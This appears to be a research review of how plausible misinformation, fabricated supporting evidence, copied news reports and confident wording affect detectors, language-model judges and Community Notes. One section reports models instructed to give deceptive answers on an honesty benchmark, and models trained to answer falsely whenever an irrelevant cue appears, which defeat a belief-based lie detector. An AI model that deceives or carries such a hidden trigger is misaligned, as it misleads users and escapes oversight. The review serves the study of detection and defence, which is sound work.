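Wan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have done best because it had written both the false claims and the support. A defender usually wouldn't know which model a propagandist had used, so the results in the other two rows are probably more realistic.

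A bigger concern is that the defence might considerably raise the false-positive rate. The model was told to issue a warning whenever the support implied that the claim was true, but genuine evidence for a true claim also implies this. Kanaan and colleagues found a similar problem with a plain warning, which reduced harmful actions but made some models refuse legitimate requests.

Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated passages as supporting their claims, and they cite this as evidence that models can recognise deceptive intent. But honest passages take sides too, so this only shows that GPT-5 could tell which side a passage was on.

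### Copies that count as confirmation

Repetition can also make a false claim look well supported, even when nobody has fabricated further evidence. News outlets often publish the same text because they share wire services, owners or press releases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Journalists treat such copies as one source, and the researchers tested whether language-model judges do the same.

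The experiment used 80 false claims about invented people, so no judge could have learned about them in training. The judges saw each claim alone or with short reports from invented outlets, and answered true or false. They accepted at most 1% of the claims shown alone. The table gives the share they accepted with reports.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
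| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly treated copies of a report as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could add little. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

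The number of outlets seems to have influenced Llama, because three copies from one outlet had no more effect than a single report. Both repetition and the number of outlets influenced Phi4. The note had little effect on either model. It had too strong an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected every claim, even though it had accepted 64% of them when given one report. Gemini also rejected every true claim that carried the note.

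The effect persisted when phi4 could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose between true and false. It accepted 33% of the claims with one report and 96% with three copies. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%.

The judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, regardless of which reports they saw. The copies therefore lowered the detection rate by making the judges more likely to accept claims, true or false. The copies couldn't make the judges much worse at telling the two apart, because the judges already had no way to do so.

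### Showing the judge one report per chain

If judges count copies as additional support, one remedy is to remove the copies beforehand. Metales and colleagues grouped matching reports into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. One test matched reports by overlapping wording, but it linked none of the reworded copies to their originals. A second test compared names, dates and numbers, and classified a later report as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new.

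The researchers inserted true or false claims into 15,084 real news articles, then ran both tests on the articles. The table shows the share of claims the judges accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
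| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Phi4's acceptance of reprinted falsehoods fell from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of true claims fell by about 10 points, because repetition had also been increasing its acceptance of those claims.

The drop to 9% is partly circular, as Metales and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the overlap test to find the chains of real reprints, so it was almost certain to link them again. In an earlier simulation, the test linked each copy with a probability of 0.92, the rate they had measured on edited reprints, and phi4's acceptance fell only to 33%. With ten copies, the test has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one, and a single missed copy looks like a second source.

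The result for reworded copies doesn't have this problem, since a language model wrote the copies without reference to either test. This result is probably the better evidence that the defence works, although the copies came from only 20 original articles. The second test recognised only 17% of the reports that human journalists had based on a shared source, perhaps because the journalists had added details of their own.

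Removing copies does not help when sources coordinate on a falsehood without copying each other, or when the model judging the claims is inaccurate for other reasons. Phi4, for example, rejected about half of the true claims whether or not it saw the copies.

### False recommendations in hospital notes

A larger study, published by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, suggests that clinical documents can make false medical advice seem more plausible. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts based on three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes in which physicians had inserted one false recommendation, 140 forum and social-media posts containing health myths, and invented clinical cases.

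*Medical False Statements*, by Dennstädt, reports that under neutral instructions, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of tests with discharge notes and 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison between notes and posts doesn't establish this, because the two contained different false claims. The physicians wrote new recommendations for the notes but selected existing posts for the myths. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which sounds harmless. The posts contained rumours, including one about rectal garlic, and the models may have seen many of them debunked in training. Presenting the same claims in both styles would have been a fairer test, and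 Science-Based Medicine mistakenly describes the experiment that way. The models also accepted few of the falsehoods in the invented clinical cases, which is hard to explain if clinical language was the main cause.

Omar and colleagues varied the framing of the same claims. The models accepted 32% of false claims under neutral instructions, 35% when the prompt said that a senior doctor endorsed the claim, and 34% when it warned of serious consequences from ignoring the advice. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt said that many people agreed with the claim. The doctor's endorsement added only 3 percentage points, compared with the 37-point difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts.

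Even those 3 points may not reflect plausibility. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the neutral prompt asks whether the text contains anything incorrect, while the prompt with the endorsement asks whether the statement is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject the claim under the neutral prompt and accept it under the other.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. All the prompts contained misinformation, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes, so a low acceptance rate could mean that a model is careful or that it rejects everything.

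### Borrowed plausibility and other causes

How to fix a detector depends on whether the support makes a false claim seem more plausible. If it does, the detector will probably need other evidence. If the detector instead accepts the claim because it was instructed to trust the supplied text, better instructions might solve much of the problem.

The experiments on fabricated support, copies and hospital notes can't fully separate these causes, because they measured how believable each claim had become only by the model's verdict. But the weak support in Wan and colleagues' study shows that extra text alone was not enough, and the single-outlet condition in Metales and colleagues' study shows that Llama was not responding to repetition alone.

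Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name. They gave 13 models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth, and the researchers chose alternatives that were equally plausible. They then attributed the tables to different sources and calculated:

Source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

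The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for one answer, so the remaining preference comes from the sources. Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social-media users. Repeating the less credible source's answer could reverse this preference.

A claim's source can therefore make it more likely to be accepted, even when its plausibility stays the same. Relying on the source isn't necessarily a mistake, since a civil registry is more likely than an anonymous user to have someone's date of birth right. The experiment also had no true answers, so it measured preferences, not failures of detection.

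*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tests the effect of repetition most directly. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. To look for this effect in language models, the researchers had four models read a simulated social-media feed in which one statement appeared five times with no supporting evidence. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest.

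The extra ratings help separate plausibility from familiarity. If repetition makes a statement more plausible, its truth rating should rise more than its other ratings, whereas all of them should rise if the model just rates familiar statements higher. Bouleimen and colleagues found an effect specific to truth in Gemma-3-4b and a rise across all the ratings in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly while some of its other ratings fell, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

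Repetition can therefore lead a model to rate a statement as more plausible, but this doesn't happen in every model. All four models were small, and none was tested as a detector, so the results don't show how often higher plausibility ratings would cause a detector to miss a false statement.

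## Whether what convinces people also misleads detectors

Misinformation does harm by convincing people, but people wouldn't always believe a claim that a model rates as plausible. In the earlier model of scores and thresholds, r is the correlation between a detector's scores and people's plausibility ratings. If r were negative, the falsehoods that people find believable would be easier to catch.

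Without direct measurements of r, the closest evidence comes from studies in which both people and detectors judged false texts. Many were designed to test whether falsehoods written by models are harder to catch than those written by people, which is a different question.

### Model-written and human-written misinformation

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), an early comparison, used 270 human-written false news items from a PolitiFact dataset. ChatGPT wrote three new versions of each, intended to keep the original meaning. Ten paid raters with no special training then read and judged a sample of the items, and GPT-4 judged the items without looking anything up. The table gives the share that the raters and GPT-4 each identified as false.

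| Text | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 40.7% | 48.6% | 62.6% |
| ChatGPT, version A | 38.4% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| ChatGPT, version B | 24.2% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| ChatGPT, version C | 21.4% | 22.0% | 41.6% |

The four kinds of text were in the same order of difficulty for people and GPT-4. Two unrelated rankings of four things would match by chance one time in 24, so this is some evidence that the texts that misled people also tended to mislead GPT-4. Both did even worse on 100 news stories that ChatGPT had invented, of which people flagged 9.6% and GPT-4 flagged 10.0%.

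The pattern was less consistent on other subjects, where only models judged the texts. GPT-4 flagged 3.8% of human-written celebrity gossip and slightly more of the ChatGPT versions, between 4.6% and 5.3%. On COVID-19 misinformation, GPT-4 caught fewer of the ChatGPT versions than of the human-written ones, but the small model Llama2-7B caught more.

These results compare authors rather than levels of plausibility, since nobody rated how believable each version was. When ChatGPT rewrote an item, its vocabulary, tone and length could all change at once. Some of the claims in version C may also have changed, because ChatGPT saw only part of the original when writing it. People's low detection rate could indicate high plausibility only for a group as a whole, because the rates are group averages. Within a group, the items that misled people may not be the ones that misled GPT-4.

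The test also contained no true items. GPT-4 accepted more than 94% of all the gossip, which suggests that it was strongly inclined to call such stories factual. As with fabricated support, the tone of the ChatGPT versions may have made people and models more willing to accept any story, true or false.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Lies*, found a smaller gap when they tested a trained classifier. They summarised human-written misinformation about COVID-19 and had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, write new items from the summaries. They then ran CT-BERT, a classifier built to detect false COVID-19 posts on Twitter, on 500 items of each kind. It missed 27 of the GPT-3 items (a detection rate of 94.6%) and 2 of the human-written ones (99.6%). Chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

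In AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions*, Jiawei Zhou attributes the gap mainly to linguistic differences between the two kinds of text. These would explain the gap without any difference in plausibility. CT-BERT learned from human-written posts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on any unfamiliar style.

The GPT-3 items may well have been more plausible too. When the researchers applied journalists' guidelines for judging information to 120 pairs, the GPT-3 items tended to meet the criteria for evidence and sources. Thirteen of the 27 missed items contained some accurate information, but without the same count for the 473 items that CT-BERT caught, one can't tell whether this made the missed items harder to catch. In rare cases, GPT-3 produced text that was sceptical of the claim it was supposed to promote, and a detector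 would have been right to pass such text.

### Judging the same fake news

*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) reports judgements of false medical news by both people and a wide range of detectors. The researchers had language models turn real articles into false ones in eight ways, and two people judged ten articles of each kind. They identified between 12.5% and 56.3% of the articles as false, depending on the method. Each figure is based on only about 20 judgements, so the margin of error is roughly 15 to 20 points. The highest and lowest rates probably do differ, but the order of those in between means little.

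The eight detectors' accuracies ranged from 57.9% to 84.2%. ChatGPT-3.5, the only one the researchers had not trained on articles from the same collection, caught 41.1% of the false articles. A version of BERT already trained on fake news caught 99.4% of them but had the lowest accuracy. Its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 97% of the true articles as false.

Sun and colleagues reported each detector's results for all the false articles together, including some that people had written. The results therefore don't show whether the articles that misled the most readers also misled the most detectors, although the same data could probably be used to check this.

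In a spring 2024 competition at Pennsylvania State University, 110 members of the university used language models to create 252 fake news stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of these and nine real stories without using the internet, and GPT-4o judged the same stories. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025) that people and GPT-4o each caught about 60% of the fake stories.

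Despite those equal rates, GPT-4o was much better than people at telling real stories from fake ones. It was 68% better at recognising real stories, so people can have recognised at most 60% of them (1/1.68). People flagged at least 40% of the real news as well as about 60% of the fake news, which is not much better than guessing. They had reason to be suspicious, because they knew that some stories were fake and the organisers had deliberately chosen unusual real ones. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the real stories during training.

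The results by topic give a better idea of whether people and models had trouble with the same stories. The table gives the share of text-only fake stories that people and models identified as fake, with topics ordered by how well people did. Each human verdict is the majority view of three people.

| Topic | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology | 58% | 50% | 73% |
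| Politics and policy | 63% | 67% | 63% |
| Scientific research | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| Local news | 67% | 29% | 46% |
| Medical studies | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| World affairs | 71% | 76% | 59% |
| Public health | 71% | 71% | 86% |
| Entertainment | 72% | 72% | 76% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people on most topics but much worse on local news. The percentages work out to 16 of 24 fake local stories caught by people and 7 by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included little about local events. The human judges were from the university, so many of them probably knew the area.

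Excluding local news, the correlation across topics between the detection rates of people and GPT-4o is 0.91, while for people and Gemini it is only 0.33. Neither figure is precise, because there are only seven topics with 7 to 33 stories in each, but the difference suggests that the correlation could vary a lot from one detector to another.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the stories by how their creators produced them. In one group of 13 stories, people caught 5, GPT-4o caught 10 and Gemini caught 11. In another group of 11, people caught 7 and GPT-4o caught 3. The groups are small, but GPT-4o caught more than people in the first and fewer in the second, which would be surprising if both were responding to the same features.

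Detection rates alone don't show whether people and a detector miss the same falsehoods, so researchers would ideally also report how often both miss the same one. If each misses 40 of 100 falsehoods, they could share anywhere from none to all 40 of those misses. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 16 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). A number well above 16 would mean that the falsehoods that convince people also tend to escape the detector.

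### Falsehoods stated with confidence

A confident tone can make a statement more convincing without changing what it claims. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), three open models gave false answers in plain, credible or maximally certain wording. With each answer, the model reported two numbers between 0 and 1, which the paper calls belief and commitment. Belief was the model's estimate of how likely the answer was to be true, and commitment was its estimate of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged.

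The table gives averages for deceptive answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests models' honesty.

| Wording | Qwen3 commitment | Qwen3 belief | GPT-OSS commitment | GPT-OSS belief | GLM commitment | GLM belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Credible | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Maximally certain | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

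Commitment roughly doubled from the plain answers to the maximally certain ones, while belief stayed close to 0.05, the lowest value the scale allowed. Commitment rose partly because the models had instructions to report high confidence in the maximally certain answers. It is more surprising that belief did not rise.

Commitment also seems to matter to readers. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question without seeing the models' reports, in 78% of pairs they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Asad and colleagues did not vary commitment on its own, so some other quality might explain the preference.

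The researchers then used low belief as a detector. In a test where some answers were deceptive though nobody had asked for falsehoods, it separated deceptive from other answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3 and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. Low commitment did worse for Qwen3, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73. The paper's highest AUC, 0.99, comes from pooling answers given under different instructions, so it may partly reflect differences between the instructions.

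In this case, what appealed to readers apparently did not mislead the detector. But the detector was the same model that had written the answer, and a model that has just followed an instruction to say something false would probably report low belief in it. To test this, the researchers showed the models their earlier answers in a new conversation, without the instruction. For the false answers given on request, average belief rose to at most 0.27, so the models could still recognise most of them as doubtful. A detector judging someone else's text lacks this advantage if it never learned the relevant fact.

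The method failed on some models that had learned to give false answers as if they were true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared in the prompt. For two of these models, the average belief in false answers was 0.84 and 0.87. For one of the two, belief, commitment and the probabilities of the model's words all had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

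### Doubt and confident error

Ordinary hallucinations are often more like the answers of those specially trained models, because they aren't deliberate falsehoods. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, studied such errors and defined plausibility as confidence, meaning that the answer does not explicitly express doubt. They argue that fluency is no longer a useful way to distinguish answers, because nearly everything current models write is fluent, whereas a confident error gives readers no cue to check it.

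Confidence in this sense differs from believability. "The library definitely closes at three in the morning" is confident but implausible, and "I think it closes at six, but I'm not sure" is plausible but not confident. Researchers can still use the definition to test whether detectors respond to falsity or to signs of doubt.

Kim and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answer trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they asked the question again with different wording, instructions and settings, then sorted the errors into three kinds:

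- **Correctable:** at least one variation produced the right answer.
- **Doubtful:** no variation produced the right answer, but the model expressed doubt at least once.
- **Persistent:** the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

They sorted the errors twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an added instruction that invited "I don't know" as an answer. The table gives the approximate share of errors of each kind and the average share missed by seven detectors that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

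| Kind of error | Share of errors, answer only | Missed, answer only | Share of errors, doubt invited | Missed, doubt invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Doubtful | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |

The detectors saw only the original questions, so inviting doubt mostly moved the same errors into different categories. The last row therefore doesn't show that detectors got worse when models could express doubt. The useful comparison is in the last column, where the detectors missed 31% of doubtful errors (those about which a model would admit doubt if invited) and 50% of persistent errors (those it would go on asserting).

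The detectors also gave doubtful errors a higher average hallucination score, 0.57 compared with 0.42 for each of the other two kinds. They therefore seem better at finding doubt than at finding confident mistakes. The 50% figure is uncertain, because persistent errors made up only 4% of the total when the researchers invited doubt, and the standard deviation across the seven detectors was 33.5 points.

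The result is fairly unsurprising, because a detector that measures a model's uncertainty has little basis for telling a falsehood from a fact when the model is equally confident in both. Methods that relied on the model's stated uncertainty were the worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal activations were the best.

People did not judge any of these answers, so the study doesn't measure r. But if readers generally prefer confident answers, as they did in Asad and colleagues' comparisons, persistent errors may be especially likely to mislead both readers and detectors that look for uncertainty. Confident wording may still convince readers of deliberate falsehoods, but the model that wrote them can often identify them as false.

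### When text that misleads people is easier for classifiers

Text that convinces people can also be easier for detectors to catch, at least when the task is to decide whether a machine wrote it. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 wrote passages using three rules for choosing each word. After practising on ten examples, university students judged whether a person or a machine had written each passage. The researchers also trained a separate BERT classifier for each rule, using 250,000 machine-written passages and as many human-written ones.

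| Words GPT-2 could choose | People's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% | 0.99 |
| All but the least likely | 77% | 81% | 0.89 |
| Any word | 71% | 79% | 0.92 |

The classifier most easily detected the passages that people found hardest to detect. Ippolito and colleagues explain that unlikely words sometimes produce strange or contradictory sentences, which people notice. When GPT-2 could use only the likeliest words, it made fewer of these mistakes but used common words too often, a statistical pattern that people rarely notice but a classifier can easily learn.

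The reversal depends on only one of the three rules. When the other two are compared, people and the classifier were both slightly more accurate on passages from the same rule. The reversal also depends on how the researchers trained the classifier. A classifier trained on passages in which GPT-2 could choose any word was only 47.8% accurate on the passages that were hardest for people, which were also the hardest for that classifier.

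Ippolito and colleagues also report how often people and classifiers agreed about individual passages, which the misinformation studies above mostly leave out. If people are right with probability a and a classifier with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that they agree is:

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the three rows of the table, this gives an agreement of 61% to 67%. The actual agreement was 61% to 70%, depending on the classifier. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people and classifiers made mostly unrelated errors.

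Probable wording also has opposite implications for fact-checking and machine-authorship detection. Lee and colleagues treated it as a sign of truth when they used GPT-2's perplexity to check facts, but in authorship detection it can be a sign that a machine wrote the text. A predictably worded falsehood could therefore pass the fact-checker and still be flagged as machine-written.

### Recent results on machine authorship

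The best authorship detectors have improved considerably since GPT-2. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and matching passages from each of four language models. The table gives the range of error rates across six kinds of writing, from novels to restaurant reviews.

| Detector | Human-written text wrongly flagged | Machine-written text missed |
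|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of writing on the same passages they used for testing, so these rates probably make the detectors look a little better than they are. RoBERTa, the only open-source detector, was trained on GPT-2's output. Its failure on text from newer models fits Ippolito and colleagues' finding that a classifier can do badly on text unlike its training examples.

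By late 2026, general language models could tell machine-written text from human writing without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate.

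Familiarity with the test documents doesn't seem to explain these scores. On 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The models did worse on texts for which a person supplied the ideas and a machine wrote or edited the prose. Fable 5.2 identified the machine's contribution in 81% of these texts.

Neither evaluation compared the detectors with human readers on the same texts, so they can't show whether the reversal from 2019 still holds. But current models write much more convincingly than GPT-2 did, and the best detectors still identify nearly all of their text. So writing that seems natural to people can still be easy for detectors to identify as machine-generated.

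### Why recognising the author does not reveal the truth

A detector that reliably identifies machine-written text may still be unable to recognise falsehoods. Suppose there are 1,000 machine-written texts and 1,000 human-written ones, and 10% of each group are false. If the detector flags 97% of the machine-written texts, true and false alike, and none of the human-written ones, it flags 97 false texts and 873 true ones.

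If someone used the detector to find falsehoods, it would flag 97 of 200 false statements and 873 of 1,800 true ones, so its detection rate and false-positive rate would both be 48.5%. Its AUC for falsity would be 0.50, the same as guessing, even though it is nearly perfect at recognising machine-written text.

The detector would be somewhat more useful if machines wrote falsehoods more often than people did. If 30% of the machine-written texts and 10% of the human-written ones were false, its AUC for falsity would rise to 0.65. All of that improvement would come from the difference in falsehood rates between the two groups, because the detector would still flag true and false machine-written texts at the same rate. It would also miss every falsehood written by a person.

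Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or a machine had come up with a text's ideas, and Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time on the smaller sample. But knowing the source of an idea doesn't establish whether it is true either, because people and machines can both be right or wrong.

Schuster and colleagues also found in an experiment that detecting machine-written text is different from detecting false text. Their classifier could reliably spot a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article, but it was much worse at judging whether such sentences were true. They also tested it on news articles in which they had reversed the meaning of some statements. Its accuracy was 53% with two changes per article and 65% with six or ten. They explain that people's style tends to change when they lie, while a language model's style stays much the same whether its output is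 true or false.

A badly designed test can make authorship detection look like fact-checking, much as the writing-style shortcut did in MedHallu. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues trained did better when the researchers removed the false articles written by people. The researchers suggest that these articles had made it harder to distinguish machine-written falsehoods from real news. But without them, every false article came from a machine and every true one from a person, so a detector could do well just by recognising which articles a machine had written. To rule this out, a test needs true and false texts from both people and machines.

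## What the findings mean for defences against synthetic misinformation

Most claims that a platform or newsroom screens are true, so even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive and 2% of them are false. A detector like the first one in the score model flags 63% of false claims and 16% of true ones, so it catches 126 of the 200 falsehoods and raises about 1,560 false alarms. If the falsehoods become more plausible, it catches only 25% of them, or 50, and still raises about 1,560 false alarms.

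Raising the plausibility threshold for passing a claim lets the detector catch as many false claims as before, but it then flags half of all true claims.

| False claims | True claims flagged | Falsehoods caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 126 | 1,560 | 12 |
| More plausible | 16% | 50 | 1,560 | 31 |
| More plausible, stricter detector | 50% | 126 | 4,900 | 39 |

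The stricter setting catches 76 more falsehoods but raises about 44 extra false alarms for each one. Either someone must check thousands of flagged claims, or the platform will cast doubt on thousands of true ones.

If π is the share of claims that are false, R the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then the odds that a flagged claim is false are:

Odds = π / (1 − π) × R / F

If 2% of claims are false, the first term is 1/49, so most flagged claims will be true unless R is more than 49 times F. For most of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 63% of falsehoods would need a false-positive rate below 1.3%. In the table, R/F is 3.9 in the first row, 1.6 in the second and 1.3 in the third.

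Real systems can be just as far from that target. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check whether citations in scientific papers are genuine, estimates that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. The formula above implies that GPT-5.1's detection rate was only about twice its false-positive rate. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct at that base rate.

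A false alarm can do harm even if nobody officially endorses it. In October 2025, a proposed note on the social network X said that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note was wrong and X never approved it, but screenshots spread, a senator repeated the claim, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation.

### Plausible claims on Community Notes

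The note about the protest came from Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post if raters who usually disagree find the note helpful.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, tested whether this system neglects plausible falsehoods. The study used human raters, not automatic detectors. The researchers collected 2,250 posts about vaccine safety from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note that called it misleading. They then had 382 American adults rate from 1 to 5 how believable the posts were and how hard they would be to fact-check. Two people rated each post without seeing the notes.

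X had displayed a note on only 6.9% of the posts. People tended to find a post more believable if they thought it would be hard to check. Average believability was 2.80 for posts they called very difficult to check and 1.70 for those they called very easy. In the table, which gives the share of posts with a displayed note, "low" and "easy" mean a rating of 1, and "high" and "hard" mean 3 or more.

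| Believability | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| High | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Believable claims that were hard to check received notes less than half as often as unbelievable claims that were easy to check. Most of that gap comes from difficulty. Hard claims had notes about 3.6 percentage points less often than easy claims of similar believability, while believable claims had them only about 1.2 points less often than unbelievable claims of similar difficulty. Believability alone was a borderline predictor of whether a post had a note (p = 0.063), and it predicted very little once the researchers accounted for difficulty (p = 0.34).

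Volunteers proposed as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but they rated the notes on hard claims less. Each extra point of difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for the leading note, which received 69 on average. Raters were no more likely to call the notes on hard claims incorrect or biased. Wack and colleagues conclude that volunteers avoid the effort of judging difficult claims. But the notes on hard claims also cited slightly fewer links, and raters more often said that these notes missed key points. Some people may have given no rating because they couldn't tell whether the note was right. A detector would ideally also withhold judgment when it can't tell.

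The believability ratings are a weak point. People rating the same post agreed so little that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.10 for believability and 0.08 for difficulty. With this much noise, individual ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.09 even if believability and difficulty matched perfectly across posts, but the actual correlation was 0.29. Much of the link must therefore come from the individual raters, because people who believed a claim also tended to think it would be hard to check. Such noise usually weakens a relationship with an outside outcome, though, so the true effect of difficulty on notes could be larger than the table shows.

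Some of the posts may also have been true. Wack and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check all of them with web search, passing doubtful cases to GPT-5, and the models classified 72% as false and 17% as true. They classified 18% of the easy posts, 15% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones as true, so differences in truth don't seem to explain why hard claims had fewer notes. The models also took longer over hard posts (77 seconds against 66) and were slightly less confident about them. This is close to a test of an automatic detector on claims that people had rated, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody independently established which posts were false. The paper also reports the models' verdicts by difficulty rather than believability.

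### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, although people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own system, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed and used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

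AI-written notes also reach readers more often overall. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* puts the rates at 18.0% for AI-written notes and 8.9% for human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. The choice of posts probably explains some of this difference. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human-written notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI-written notes and 18.0% of the human-written ones. However, the AI-written notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Volunteers who had rated every note on a post gave the AI-written ones slightly higher scores for helpfulness.

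Li and Bakker's AI writer did especially well on health claims and conspiracy theories, for which good sources are plentiful. Its typical mistake was correcting things that needed no correction, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of the ratings that found fault with an AI-written note, compared with 25.7% for human-written notes.

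None of these studies separates plausible claims from implausible ones, so they don't show whether AI writers narrow the gap that Wack and colleagues found. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because hard claims already had as many proposed notes as easy ones, and AI writers add more notes without adding raters.

The Community Writer could widen the gap. To save volunteers' time, it uses a model trained on earlier outcomes to skip posts that seem unlikely to end up with a displayed note. In the largest feed of candidate posts, this filter kept only 17% of posts. With the filter, the system could reach 56% of all posts that had successful human-written notes, down from 73%. If past raters neglected plausible, difficult claims, the model may learn to skip posts that make them. Nobody seems to have tested this, but X could do so by having people rate a sample of the discarded posts.

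X has also tried notes that an AI system drafts and volunteers help revise. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that revision made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached readers, again largely because they lacked ratings. About three-quarters of the posts they were written for had no other proposed notes. Those posts may have been harder to check, though De and colleagues leave this open.

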